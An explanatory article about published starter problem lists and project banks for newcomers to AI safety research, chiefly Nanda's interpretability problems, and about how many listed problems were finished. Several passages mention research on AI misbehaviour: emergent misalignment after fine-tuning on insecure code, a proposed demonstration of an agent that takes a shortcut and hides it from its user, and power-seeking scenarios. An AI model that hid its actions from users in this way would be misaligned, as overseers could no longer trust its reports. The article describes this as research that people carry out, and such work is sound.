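# Starter problem lists and project banks for newcomers to AI safety research

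## What a starter problem list is and which part of mentoring it replaces

A starter problem list is a published set of concrete open problems, meant for newcomers to a research field to use without supervision. Such lists have become common in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. The best known is Neel Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of posts that began in December 2022. Nanda, who went on to lead an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote it for people who wanted to try research on the inner workings of neural networks and did not know where to start.

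In most sciences a beginner gets a first problem from a supervisor, but AI safety has too few supervisors for its beginners. MATS, a fellowship that places newcomers with experienced researchers, received 2,203 applications for its summer 2026 round and made 126 offers (5.7%), according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026). *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), an overview of hiring in the field, reports that many similar fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, based on its author's unpublished count. It also projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete such programmes in 2026.

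These figures overstate the number of people left without a mentor, since one person may apply to several programmes, and many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for. But after interviewing 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, MATS also concluded that technical organisations lack senior people who can supervise, because each senior person can mentor only so many juniors before quality falls. Willingness to mentor is not the only limit, since MATS's *Summer 2025* reports 115 applications from prospective mentors for that round, in which 57 mentors worked with 98 fellows.

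Newcomers who don't get into a programme or course still need a first project, and a starter problem list is one place to find it. Participants may be able to choose from a project bank, which is a maintained collection of scoped projects that the programme or course offers them, often with a named supervisor for each.

### Mechanistic interpretability, circuits and sparse autoencoders

Several of the most-used lists concern mechanistic interpretability, which examines the internal parts of neural networks to learn how they compute their outputs. Developers design the training process, but training sets the network's millions or billions of numbers, and nobody writes down the procedure those numbers carry out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) counts a network as understood when people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its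 behaviour or reach some other practical goal. One example in the paper is a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network used a method based on the Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would. Researchers recognised the method only in retrospect.

A circuit is a set of a network's components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In language models these components are often attention heads, which move information from earlier words in a text to later ones. One much-studied circuit in GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Researchers find the members of a circuit by deleting or altering one component at a time and watching how the output changes. This method can mislead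 them. When they delete an important head from the GPT-2 Small circuit, a later head takes over its work, so the deleted head looks less important than it was. In *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda gives newcomers the example problem of finding out whether other kinds of head have backups too.

Single neurons make poor units of analysis, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition: a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, provided that each feature is active only rarely. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active, hopefully interpretable, features. It takes a vector x of the model's activity, computes from it a much longer vector f whose entries are mostly zero, and rebuilds an approximation x̂ from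 f. In the classic version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises activity among the features, and the constant λ sets the balance between them. The reconstructions still lose a good deal. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced GPT-4's own activity with the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

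### The four stages of research and what a mentor does in each

Nanda's *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025) divides a research project into ideation, exploration, understanding and distillation. Nanda bases this division on supervising more than 20 papers and presents it as a personal model that may not suit everyone.

Ideation is the choice of a problem. It can take a long search across several areas, or no time at all if a mentor supplies the problem. Most of it is problem selection, which means generating candidate questions, comparing them and deciding which is worth working on. The next step is scoping, which means turning a research interest into a question with a method, materials, a rough time budget and a stopping point. Selection and scoping both depend on research taste, which is the ability, built by experience, to judge which ideas and directions are promising. Beginners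 have little of it, so a mentor provides some of that judgement and also points to the few papers worth reading first. Nanda adds that another good source of suggestions, such as somebody else's research agenda, can replace the mentor at this stage. A starter problem list is one such source.

During exploration, a researcher starts with a problem and looks for a hypothesis by running many quick experiments, plotting the results in different ways and following up whatever looks odd. Nanda told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that this is often more than half of an interpretability project, and that people often do not realise it is a stage. They have no hypothesis yet and feel that they are failing. A mentor can tell them that this is normal and, more usefully, which anomalies deserve another day.

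In the understanding stage, a researcher tests a specific claim, such as that a chat model stores a summary of the user's request at the special token that ends the user's turn. A good experiment gives different results depending on which of several explanations is true, and beginners lack the feel for the subject needed to design one. They also have to doubt results they are attached to, since a bug may have produced them or a much simpler method may do just as well. A mentor helps here because they have seen promising results fail before and have no stake in this one.

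During distillation, the researcher reduces the findings to a few claims, with evidence strong enough for a sceptical reader. Nanda advises fellows to begin this stage a month before a conference deadline, partly because writing exposes missing experiments. The mentor now acts as a test reader and may later be a reference. References matter a lot in AI safety. The employers MATS interviewed learned far more from a trusted colleague's endorsement than from credentials, interviews or even publications.

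This mentoring can take little of the mentor's time. Nanda told 80,000 Hours about taking on eight MATS fellows roughly every six months, putting them in pairs, and meeting each pair for an hour and a half a week, often without reading their code. Such short meetings can still help because some research skills get feedback much more slowly than others. Researchers can find out whether code works within minutes or hours, but they may need days or weeks to learn whether an experiment was good, and months to learn whether the project was a good idea. A beginner working alone therefore waits months for a single lesson in choosing problems, while a mentor can give an opinion on five ideas in an afternoon. Nanda is a supervisor estimating the value of supervision, and tries to select fellows who can already work fairly independently, so this account is better evidence of what a good mentor can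 do for able students than of what mentors add on average.

### What a list supplies

A list covers most of the first stage. Nanda's gives reasons to care about each group of problems, along with practical tips and reading, and roughly rates the difficulty of most problems. An experienced researcher has already done the part beginners find hardest, which is thinking up candidate problems and discarding the hopeless ones. The reader still has to pick an entry, check that nobody has already finished it, and scope it if it is vague.

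For the remaining stages, a list offers every reader the same advice, whatever happens in their project. It can include a warning to check for bugs before celebrating a result, but it takes a mentor to look at a particular graph and find the bug, or to tell someone in the third week that their idea won't work. The list's author can't write this feedback in advance because it depends on results that don't exist yet.

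Nanda did not present the list as a full substitute for a mentor. In the introduction to *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, he describes good research as a difficult skill that is especially hard to gain without mentorship, and suggests writing to PhD students and other junior researchers, who often respond well. He also points to a tracker, a shared spreadsheet made by Jay Bailey that lists the problems and lets people record finished work, work in progress and requests for help. A reader might find a collaborator through it and get some criticism of their work, though quite possibly from another beginner.

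### Five kinds of list

Newcomers looking for a project will find similar documents written by different people for different purposes. Nanda's December 2022 list, a newcomer's list in the strict sense, favours problems on which a beginner can make progress. Nanda warned that it left out many important directions because they were less concrete.

Other lists come from a research team's surplus ideas. The interpretability team at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, had finished several projects and drawn up more ideas for the next ones than it could pursue, so it published them in July 2024. Such ideas are closer to what specialists currently want to know, but the team first wrote them for itself, with its own skills in mind.

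Some lists come from a single paper. In early 2025, two of the researchers who had discovered emergent misalignment published ideas for follow-up work. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on the narrow task of writing insecure code makes it behave badly in many other ways. The two researchers planned to try some of the ideas themselves but did not yet know which. They chose not to track who was working on what, because they thought the problems were open-ended enough for separate groups to avoid duplicating each other.

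The January 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues is the fourth kind, a field review of open problems. Apollo Research compiled it for the funder Schmidt Sciences from the views of some thirty researchers, to identify which directions the field should prioritize. Its problems are therefore large. One is how to divide a network into its true working parts. Whole teams have worked on this for years, and no beginner could settle it in two weeks. A newcomer can learn from the review which problems matter, but must then do nearly all the work of narrowing one down to a manageable project.

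The fifth kind is the project bank. SPAR, a programme that matches aspiring researchers with mentors for part-time projects, offered more than 80 projects in a 2025 round. Each entry is partly an advertisement for a supervisor, who can later fill in whatever the description leaves vague. Unlike readers of a public list, applicants have to be accepted.

### From *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* to lists of lists

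The format is older than its use for beginners. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in 2016 by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, set out five problems, including how to stop a system from gaming its objective and how to supervise it when checking every action is impractical. The paper used a cleaning robot as its running example and proposed experiments for each problem. It was written for machine learning researchers, who already knew how to run a project but lacked safety questions they could study with familiar tools.

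Six years later Nanda used the format for readers who also lacked research skills, and added the tips and difficulty ratings they needed. In July 2024 Nanda put a note at the top calling the list fairly out of date and no longer a reliable source of problems worth working on. The list did not mention SAEs at all, though they had become a major topic by then. Some of its entries were stale, meaning that the problem had been solved or superseded, was impossible to run as written, or was no longer thought worth doing. Apollo's team published its own ideas the same month and gave the age of Nanda's list as a reason.

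More lists followed from organisations with research agendas to promote. Anthropic's Alignment Science team published a set of directions in January 2025 that it compared to a tasting menu. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research gathered more than 100 suggestions from over 20 specialists for work on evaluations, which test what AI models can and will do. By 2025 and 2026 there were enough lists for people to compile lists of them, covering interpretability, evaluations, governance and the security of AI agents together. At least one compiler leaves out nearly everything from before 2024.

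## What a list entry specifies and what it leaves open

Entries in Nanda's list are short. Many are a single sentence, and the full text of number 3.5 is "Taking the minimum or maximum of two ints". A newcomer can start from an entry this short because Nanda also gives advice that applies to whole groups of problems.

### The parts of a category post

Each of the nine category posts in *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* has a motivation section, tips, resources and, last, the problems. The motivation explains why the area matters and what excites Nanda about it, in enough detail that someone who reads nothing else should still get an overview of the field. The tips cover technical points and common mistakes. The resources include background reading and software, especially TransformerLens, Nanda's library for reading and editing the activity inside GPT-style models.

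Much of the scoping help is in the tips. For circuits in real language models, Nanda advises readers to pick a behaviour where the model gives one of two one-word answers, because they can then measure the gap between its scores for the right and wrong words. He recommends finding the smallest model that can do the task, then trying many variations of the input to learn what makes the model fail before looking inside the model. He also advises readers to keep looking for a boring explanation, because he counts convoluted explanations of simple phenomena among the biggest beginner mistakes.

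Nanda stars the problems he personally finds exciting. In the post on circuits in real language models, he starred 31 of the 38 problems, so the stars there barely narrow the choice.

The letters A to D are more useful. A marks a good beginner problem, which Nanda guesses would take a few days to two weeks. B is still approachable for beginners but is a substantial project that takes at least several weeks, and longer to do well. C is harder or fuzzier, perhaps a two-to-three-month project for an intern, and Nanda doesn't recommend it to beginners. D is an ambitious but rough idea with no time estimate, and the reader has to scope it. Some problems have a range, such as B–C, because they have an easy and a hard version or because a reader could explore them in very different depth.

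Nanda calls the ratings very rough subjective guesses, especially the times. The time estimate for an A problem applies only "after some skilling up", so it excludes the time a newcomer needs to learn the basics. Nanda doesn't report how long beginners actually took. The ratings are therefore safer for ranking problems than for planning a month's work. Nanda also considers strong excitement about a problem a good reason to try it.

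### The number of entries at each rating

Jay Bailey made the original tracker, *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, and a contributor named Kunvar later made a filterable version in Coda, an online document tool. The Coda version has 339 rows, although the number of problems in Nanda's title is 200.

| Category | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy language models | 3 | 19 | 1 | 0 | 23 |
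| Circuits in real language models | 5 | 20 | 13 | 0 | 38 |
| Algorithmic problems | 9 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 33 |
| Superposition | 6 | 15 | 20 | 4 | 45 |
| Training dynamics | 6 | 23 | 8 | 1 | 38 |
| Techniques and tools | 10 | 33 | 14 | 2 | 59 |
| Image models | 0 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 18 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 7 | 10 | 5 | 22 |
| Features learned by language models | 25 | 32 | 6 | 0 | 63 |
| All | 64 | 169 | 91 | 15 | 339 |

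Half the rows are Bs and fewer than a fifth are As. Of the 64 As, 25 are in the category on learned features. A typical task in that category is to look for neurons of a given kind on Neuroscope, Nanda's website showing the texts that most activate each neuron. A newcomer who wants to work on image models or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, will find no As.

Even 64 is probably too high, because the Coda version replaces each difficulty range with a single letter. Bailey's spreadsheet gives ranges for 19 of the first 98 entries. The Coda version keeps the easier letter for 14 of these and the harder one for five. Of the 18 entries it marks A in that stretch, five are A–B or A–C in the spreadsheet.

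The number of separate projects is also well below 339. Four rows concern how three- and four-layer models differ from two-layer ones, and each suggests a different place to look. Another 24 begin with "Using" and the number of another entry, because they build on its result. These dependencies can mislead someone who filters by difficulty. Entries 6.50 to 6.53 are all rated B, but they rely on software for comparing two models, and building that software is entry 6.49, which is rated C. Nine rows in the same category refer the reader to 6.28, a problem about attention heads, but in Nanda's post they belong under 6.29, which is about neurons. This error is a good reason to follow Bailey's advice to go back to the original post before committing to a problem.

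Six rows are labelled "Choose your own adventure" and specify little beyond an area. The task in one of them, 2.13, is to find some behaviour in natural language to explain. The Coda version lists it as an A, even though the reader has to come up with the problem.

### Three entries in detail

Problem 3.5, rated A, is to train a small network to output the smaller or larger of two integers and work out how it does this. For algorithmic problems, Nanda advises readers to borrow training code from an existing demonstration, such as his notebook on modular addition, to keep the network small, to check that the next smaller one can't do the task, and to think about how they would set the weights by hand. They still have to choose minimum or maximum, the range of integers, the type of network and the input format. If the integers run from 0 to 63, there are only 4,096 ordered pairs, so they can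 test the trained network on every one.

Suppose a newcomer chooses the maximum and a transformer with one attention head. To set the weights by hand, they could make the head attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever it attends to. Let s(n) be the head's attention score for the number n. When the head divides its attention between a larger number a and a smaller number b, the share that goes to a is

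1 / (1 + e^−(s(a) − s(b)))

If the score rises by 1 with each integer, the larger of two numbers gets 73% of the attention when they are one apart and over 99.99% when they are ten apart. If this hypothesis is right, any mistakes should cluster where the two numbers are close together, which the newcomer can check. If the mistakes fall somewhere else, the network is probably using another method.

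The entry doesn't specify when the problem is finished. Bailey's spreadsheet links to a notebook for problem 3.5 and also records some work from July 2023 on the maximum of a longer list, including steps towards formalising it in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A beginner could reasonably stop at the notebook.

Problem 2.22, rated B, is to understand how GPT-Neo completes the sentence about Mary and John, a task called indirect object identification. Researchers at Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had already explained how GPT-2 Small does this, using 26 attention heads in seven groups. Roughly, the heads detect which name appears twice, suppress it, and output the other name. GPT-Neo is the same size, but Nanda had the impression that it relies on its MLP layers, which process information at one position in the text instead of moving it between positions.

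This entry fixes far more than 3.5 does. The newcomer has a model, a behaviour, a worked-out circuit for comparison and a first guess. They also have a method called activation patching, and Nanda's tutorial notebook includes code for it. They first run the model on the original sentence, then on an altered one in which Mary gives the drink, so that the right answer becomes John. They run the altered sentence again, but replace the activity of one component with its activity from the original run. If D is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", the effect of that component is

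(D_patched − D_altered) / (D_original − D_altered)

A value near 1 means this component is enough to restore the original answer. A value near 0 means patching it alone has little effect, possibly because the information also travels by other routes.

The newcomer can get this far largely by following instructions. The work gets harder if the MLP layers matter. A model of this size has 144 attention heads but nearly 37,000 MLP neurons. The newcomer has to decide whether to study whole layers, single neurons or combinations of neurons, and how complete an explanation must be to count as understanding. They also have to test the premise, since Nanda wrote only that GPT-Neo "seems" to work this way. Problem 2.18, the same task in Stanford's retrained copies of GPT-2 Small, is rated A, and Nanda expects Redwood's code to work there almost unchanged.

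Problem 3.28, rated D, reads "Explore the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis". The hypothesis is that a large untrained network contains a much smaller network that, if trained alone from the same starting weights, would reach about the same accuracy as the full network in no more training steps. Nanda's only suggestion is to build a small algorithmic model that makes the phenomenon easier to study.

The newcomer has to supply everything else, and two B-rated entries in the training dynamics category show how they might do it. In 5.9, they take a toy model that learns to continue repeated sequences and test whether tampering with its starting weights stops it from learning this. In 5.11, they find the weights that form an important circuit at the end of training, delete those weights at the start of a new run, and measure how much this delays or prevents learning. The scientific interest is much the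 same as in 3.28, but these entries specify a system, an intervention and a measurement. Even 5.11 leaves the newcomer to add a control, such as deleting the same number of weights at random, because deleting any weights might slow learning.

| | 3.5: minimum or maximum (A) | 2.22: names in GPT-Neo (B) | 3.28: lottery tickets (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Fixed, apart from minimum or maximum and the range of numbers | Fixed, with a guess at the answer that needs checking | Topic only |
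| Model | The newcomer designs and trains one | GPT-Neo | The newcomer designs one |
| Method | General advice on testing hypotheses | Activation patching at first, then open | Open |
| Starting code | Training code from an existing demonstration | TransformerLens and a tutorial notebook | None specified |
| Time | A few days to two weeks, after learning the basics | At least several weeks | No estimate |
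| Stopping point | Open | Open | Open |

The missing stopping points matter most to someone working alone. Without a supervisor to say when a half-finished explanation is ready to write up, a beginner may polish it for another month or abandon it too early. They can avoid this by deciding beforehand what will count as finished. For problem 3.5, that could be a set of hand-chosen weights that gives the same answer as the trained network on at least 99% of the pairs.

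### Lists that research teams wrote

Apollo Research's interpretability team published a list of more than 45 project ideas in July 2024. The list gives the name of whoever proposed each idea, but no difficulty ratings or time estimates. The team warned that some projects were much more precisely scoped than others and that not every member considered every project a high priority.

Entries vary widely in how much they specify. One idea is just to apply sparse autoencoders and a related tool to Whisper, a speech model, continuing someone's earlier work. Another is to explain the whole of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Its proposer gives the dimensions of the encoder's input, output and weights, the layers to attach it to, and the goal of labelling every feature and every connection between features. A reader could start writing code from that description, but finishing would be far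 too much work for a first project.

A few ideas come with a useful measure of success. To understand a tiny language model completely, Lucius Bushnaq proposes finding every simple rule in its weights, rewriting those rules as Python code, and comparing the code's performance with the model's. A newcomer could stop at any point and report how much of the performance the rules recover. Another idea is to find features that recur across many language models, and the team added a "downscoped" version limited to the early layers.

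Apollo's team also invited readers to get in touch, and two members gave their email addresses beside particular ideas. Contact can save a newcomer a lot of work. For example, one idea on the list was to check whether sparse autoencoders learn pairs of features that point in opposite directions. Since the features can only be positive, an autoencoder might need two of them to represent something that varies both ways. A commenter replied that in an autoencoder with 256,000 features trained on GPT-4, only 286 features had a near-opposite, by a strict measure. This doesn't settle the question for other models, but it would be useful to anyone about to spend two weeks on it.

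*Open problems in emergent misalignment* (2025) is narrower. Its 22 numbered problems, in six groups, all build on the insecure-code experiment. The two researchers who compiled it supplied their code and training data, and recommended that people with little experience of open models start with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, at about $32 per run on GPT-4o. One problem is to mix harmless examples into the insecure code and see how the effect changes, but the newcomer has to choose the proportions. Testing four proportions with three runs each would cost about $384.

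Repeated runs are necessary because models trained in the same way can differ a lot in how badly they behave. Answers also vary from one sample to the next, and small changes in the wording of a question can have large effects. The researchers warned that this made the problems much harder than they might look, and an exchange in the comments suggests they were right. One reader had fine-tuned a Gemini model, put each question to it five times and seen no misaligned answers. The reply was that five might be too few, because one of the models in the original paper gave such answers only about 5% of the time. At that rate, the chance of seeing none in five samples is 0.95⁵, or 77%. The reader would have needed 59 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. None of the problems specifies a sample size, so a beginner who took too few samples could mistake an uninformative test for a negative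 result.

The longest of these lists is *A long list of open problems and concrete projects in evals* (2025), which Marius Hobbhahn coordinates. He wanted it to serve both newcomers with a few days or weeks to spare and people, such as PhD students, looking for a paper topic. The organisers wrote in its announcement, *100+ concrete projects and open problems in evals*, that they had spent four months collecting suggestions and also hoped to help people coordinate.

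Most entries have a difficulty, a time estimate and a credit. The time estimates are often too wide to plan by, such as one week to several months, because they cover everything from a minimal version of the project to a serious study. Some entries consist of a few papers to replicate and extend, while others give full instructions. For example, to improve an existing test of AI models, the newcomer reads its questions closely, writes a scoring guide from 1 to 10 with an example for each score, and has a language model grade every question. They check some of the highest, lowest and randomly chosen grades against their own judgement, and revise the guide until the two agree. Then they use a language model to write better questions.

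Some contributors also discussed what happens if a project fails, which Nanda's entries rarely do. One project is to build a realistic demonstration of an AI agent that takes a shortcut its user would object to and hides it. Hobbhahn was unsure whether this was possible with current models, and wrote that a report of three months of unsuccessful attempts would also be useful evidence that alignment methods work fairly well. This gives the newcomer a worthwhile result either way and a rough idea of when to give up. A few contributors also offered to supervise, which makes their entries similar to those in a project bank.

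### Tight and loose entries

One of the most specific entries on the evaluations list concerns whether models act as they say they would. The newcomer starts with an existing set of multiple-choice questions about, for example, seeking power. They rewrite one by hand as a short scenario in which the model can act freely, write a few more with a language model's help, and use these as examples for converting the whole set. They then measure how well the answers predict the actions, both across the set and over 100 runs of a single question and its matching scenario. A competent programmer could start the same afternoon, and the project is estimated to take two to ten days.

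The newcomer can start quickly but gets less practice at making research decisions, because the contributor has already chosen the question, the data, the procedure and the comparison. The newcomer mostly decides which tendency to study and whether each scenario is a fair translation, which takes some judgement but not much. With 3.5 the newcomer also has to design the network and form a hypothesis about it, and with 3.28 they have to find a question. A looser entry leaves more of the decisions to the beginner, who is also more likely to get stuck or to choose badly with nobody there to point it out. Nanda advises starting with a problem selected for being tractable and trying harder ones after learning some skills.

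Tight entries also depend more on particular tools. The first twelve entries in the category on learned features involve Neuroscope or the kind of data it displays, and three entries on reinforcement learning concern a CarperAI model that was still "forthcoming" when Nanda wrote about it. The emergent misalignment researchers warned that OpenAI might stop accepting their training data at any moment. They had already had to remove the most suspicious examples to pass its checks. Entry 3.28 names no tools, so it avoids this problem.

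Tools affect the ratings as well. One C-rated problem in the superposition category is to study T5 XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, and Nanda warns of "major infrastructure pain" because TransformerLens doesn't support it. Problem 2.18 is easy largely because Redwood's code can be reused. A rating can therefore reflect the software available when Nanda wrote the list as much as the difficulty of the idea, and a reader with different software may find a C easier than a B.

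A list's author can reduce the trade-off by giving the same problem in more than one size, as Apollo's team did with its downscoped version and Nanda did with ranges. Readers can also do this themselves. Someone could begin with 2.18 and run Redwood's code on one of the Stanford models, where they have a known circuit to compare with and few decisions to make. They could then move on to GPT-Neo in 2.22, using the same sentences and measure, and start making their own decisions where the old explanation stops working.

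## How many listed problems became finished projects

By January 2025, people had recorded some work on 29 of Nanda's problems, which is 14.5% of the 200 in the title or 8.6% of the 339 rows in the Coda version. Nobody counted how many beginners started a problem, so neither figure shows what share of them finished. The trackers are more useful for seeing which problems people took up and for tracing a few results back to the list.

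### From reading an entry to recording a result

A newcomer who tries problem 3.1, on how a small network sorts a list of numbers, might sign their name in the tracker. They then train the network, work out what it is doing, write up the answer, publish it and get a link added to the tracker. They can give up at any point, usually without leaving a record.

Jay Bailey's *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, from March 2023, has two columns for tracking work on each problem. "Existing Work" is for completed posts, papers and other documents. "Currently Working On" is for drafts and brainstorms, but also for people who have produced nothing yet, so a name there may mean only that someone wants to work on the problem. The Coda table has the same two columns and adds "Help Wanted", for people who would like a collaborator or a mentor. By March 2026 nobody had written anything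 in that column. A few people invited collaborators in the other columns, and one group working on a reinforcement learning problem posted a link to its chat channel.

People add notes by leaving a dated comment and waiting for approval. The date lets readers tell a recent claim from one made two years ago. The list has no column for giving up, so someone who dropped a problem after one evening in 2023 looks the same as someone who worked on it for months, and anyone who never signed doesn't appear at all.

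People also drop out at the later steps. A beginner who finds that a network sorts numbers in a fairly obvious way may not think the result is worth posting. If they do post it, they or a reader still have to remember to add it to the tracker.

### What people recorded

On 20 July 2023 the trackers listed existing work on 12 problems, according to Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023), a prediction market about the list. *Card View for COP*, which shows each row of the Coda table as a card, lists existing work on only 13 problems. People have claimed 12, with the latest claim in April 2024. Three problems have both, so 22 of the 339 rows show existing work, a claim or both.

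The 12 claims are easy to confuse with the 12 finished works of July 2023, especially in a plain-text copy of the table, where most of the finished works are missing because their cells contain only links. There are also fewer claimants than claimed problems, since Kunvar, who built the Coda version, made five of the claims within three weeks in spring 2023. Four of those five rows list no finished work, and the work listed in the fifth is by someone else.

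Bailey's spreadsheet lists existing work for 18 of its first 98 entries, while the Coda table lists it for nine of the same entries. A nineteenth is doubtful because somebody overwrote problem 3.3 with notes about finding the largest number in a list. People were still adding claims in May 2025, ten months after Nanda called the list out of date.

These 98 entries cover the first three categories and the start of the fourth. The results are more encouraging for the problems Nanda rated easiest.

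| Rating in the spreadsheet | Entries | Existing work | Claim only | No note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Harder, or a range of difficulty | 85 | 11 | 6 | 68 |

(The A row leaves out the doubtful problem 3.3, which has both notes on work and a claim.) Over half of the A problems have some finished work, compared with 13% of the rest. Only two A problems have no note. One is to find out how a network continues a sequence in which each number depends on the previous two, as in the Fibonacci numbers. The other is to try one of Nanda's separate projects on a model that plays the board game Othello.

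Subject also seems to matter. Ten of the 33 algorithmic problems have existing work, but none of the 23 problems on toy language models does, even though these come first in the list. One likely reason is that a beginner can check an algorithmic result against a known right answer. Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* calls algorithmic problems much cleaner and a great way to practise, but also less useful. Most of the toy language model problems are also rated B for difficulty, so the numbers are too small to separate the effect of subject from that of difficulty.

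The "Existing Work" column includes partial and loosely related work. For problem 3.4, on modular subtraction, someone linked what appears to be a university course project and described it as a partial solution. Problem 3.11 lists a paper with a note that it "may tackle" the problem. For 3.31, on finding separate circuits inside the Othello model, the link goes to a conceptual post. Problem 2.37 is about how larger language models add two-digit numbers, but the work listed there is on small networks trained only to do arithmetic. One of its links also appears under 3.8, so the tracker counts that work twice.

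### The prediction market

Manifold, a site where people bet play money on questions, had a market on Nanda's list. Although its title used the word "solved", the market was to resolve to the fraction of problems with work from before 1 January 2025 recorded in a column for existing work. At one point before it closed, the market stood at 23%, or 46 of 200 problems, but only eight people had traded, so the figure is little more than a handful of guesses.

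The market's creator then counted 28 problems with existing work in Bailey's spreadsheet and one more that appeared only in the Coda table. Dividing 29 by 200 gives 14.5%, which Manifold rounded down to 14%, the same percentage as for the spreadsheet alone. The creator identified the extra problem as 6.2, but the Coda table drops final zeros and shows both 6.2 and 6.20 as "6.2". The extra problem was probably 6.20, on automatically finding attention heads that continue repeated sequences, because only 6.20 has existing work in that table.

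The choice of tracker and denominator changes the result by a factor of four:

| Count | Problems | Share of 200 | Share of 339 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing work, July 2023 | 12 | 6.0% | 3.5% |
| Existing work, Coda table, March 2026 | 13 | 6.5% | 3.8% |
| Existing work or a claim, Coda table, March 2026 | 22 | 11.0% | 6.5% |
| Existing work, both trackers, January 2025 | 29 | 14.5% | 8.6% |

The best available count of recorded work is 29, because it draws on both trackers. The more consistent denominator is 339, because the creator counted finished rows, although nobody needed to do every variation of a problem.

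### Why the share is not a success rate

A success rate would be the number of finished attempts divided by the number of attempts. The trackers count problems instead, and they count them only after several kinds of loss. Ignoring repeat attempts at the same problem, the number of recorded results is roughly

R = N × f × w × t + E

Here N is the number of people who started a listed problem because of the list, f is the share of them who finished, w is the share of finishers who published, and t is the share of published work that reached a tracker. E is the number of recorded results that would have existed without the list. R is the only known quantity.

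Suppose that 9 of the 29 recorded results would have come without the list, that half of all finishers published, and that half of the published work reached a tracker. These three assumptions are invented for illustration. The remaining 20 results would then imply 80 finishers. The success rate would be 50% if 160 people had started and 5% if 1,600 had, and the trackers contain no evidence for choosing between those two numbers.

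The claims record people who at least meant to start. Of the first 98 entries in Bailey's spreadsheet, 17 have a signed claim. Nine of these have no finished work, seven do, and the other is the doubtful 3.3. In none of the seven is it clear that the person who made the claim also did the finished work. One newcomer signed up in April 2025, perhaps for practice, for a problem that had shown a finished explanation since about 2023.

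The true completion rate could easily be higher than the near-zero rate this suggests. People who finish a project have good reason to replace their claim with a link to the result, which would leave only the claims of people who didn't finish. Several rows list finished work and no claim, and some of that work may once have been claimed.

The notes also suggest that some people weren't working alone. One person claimed a problem on closing brackets as a project for a course run by BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety. Another planned to use the Othello circuits problem for a bachelor's thesis. Including the apparent course project on subtraction and a hackathon entry on number sequences, at least four of the first 98 entries went to people who already had a deadline and probably someone to read the result. If such people finish more often than beginners working alone, the trackers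 make the list look like a better substitute for supervision than it is.

### Dropout and privileged bases

Problem 4.1, rated A, is the clearest case of a result that came from the list. The starting point is a toy model of superposition, in which a small network compresses its features and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The vector x contains the features, h is the smaller hidden vector, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The hidden neurons in this model have no special status. Rotating the hidden space by a matrix O changes the weights to OW, but the output stays the same because (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀOᵀOW = WᵀW. A feature is therefore as likely to point between two neurons as along one of them.

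Nanda's entry is about whether dropout causes a model's features to line up with single neurons, which researchers call having a privileged basis. Dropout is a training method that sets each hidden value to zero with some probability. It might have this effect because it acts on neurons one at a time. This matters for interpretability because a feature that lines up with one neuron is much easier to find.

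*Dropout can create a privileged basis in the ReLU output model*, a post that Bailey's spreadsheet credits to Lewis Smith, answered the question. The entry specifies the model and the change to make, but Smith still needed a way to measure how closely features align with the axes. Smith made all features equally important and recorded the direction of the longest feature vector in each trained network. With two hidden dimensions, each direction is a point on a circle, so it is easy to see whether the points cluster around the axes.

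Without dropout, the points spread evenly. Low dropout rates pushed them away from the axes, while rates above about 50% pulled them onto the axes. The pull was a surprise, because Smith had expected either little effect or a push away from the axes. The effect weakened or vanished when features were active more often, and Smith couldn't explain why. Smith answered the question, though the result is small and concerns an artificial model.

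The post cites Nanda's list and gives the problem's number. Smith worked in machine learning, had not posted on the forum LessWrong before, and began the work while considering an application that they later put off. They published there because the list had appeared there, so the list supplied readers as well as a problem. One reader added a measurement that supported the result. Another, who had done similar work, suggested why dropout also seemed to reduce superposition. If a feature is spread over n neurons and dropout removes each with probability p, the chance that none of them is removed is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a dropout rate of 50%, that chance is one in two for a feature on one neuron and one in sixteen for a feature on four. A mentor might have offered the same idea before Smith wrote the post.

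A separate post, *Superposition and Dropout*, also found that dropout aligned features with neurons. In its smallest models, features trained with dropout shared a dimension only in opposite pairs, even when the same model without dropout represented five features. The spreadsheet links only to Smith's post, so one row can correspond to more than one finished project.

### Acronyms in GPT-2

Problem 2.4, rated B, is to explain how a language model completes a three-letter acronym. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) explained this behaviour in GPT-2 Small in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, a paper at a peer-reviewed machine learning conference. Anyone relying on the trackers would still count the problem as unfinished, because the spreadsheet has only a claim from July 2023 and the Coda table has nothing for it.

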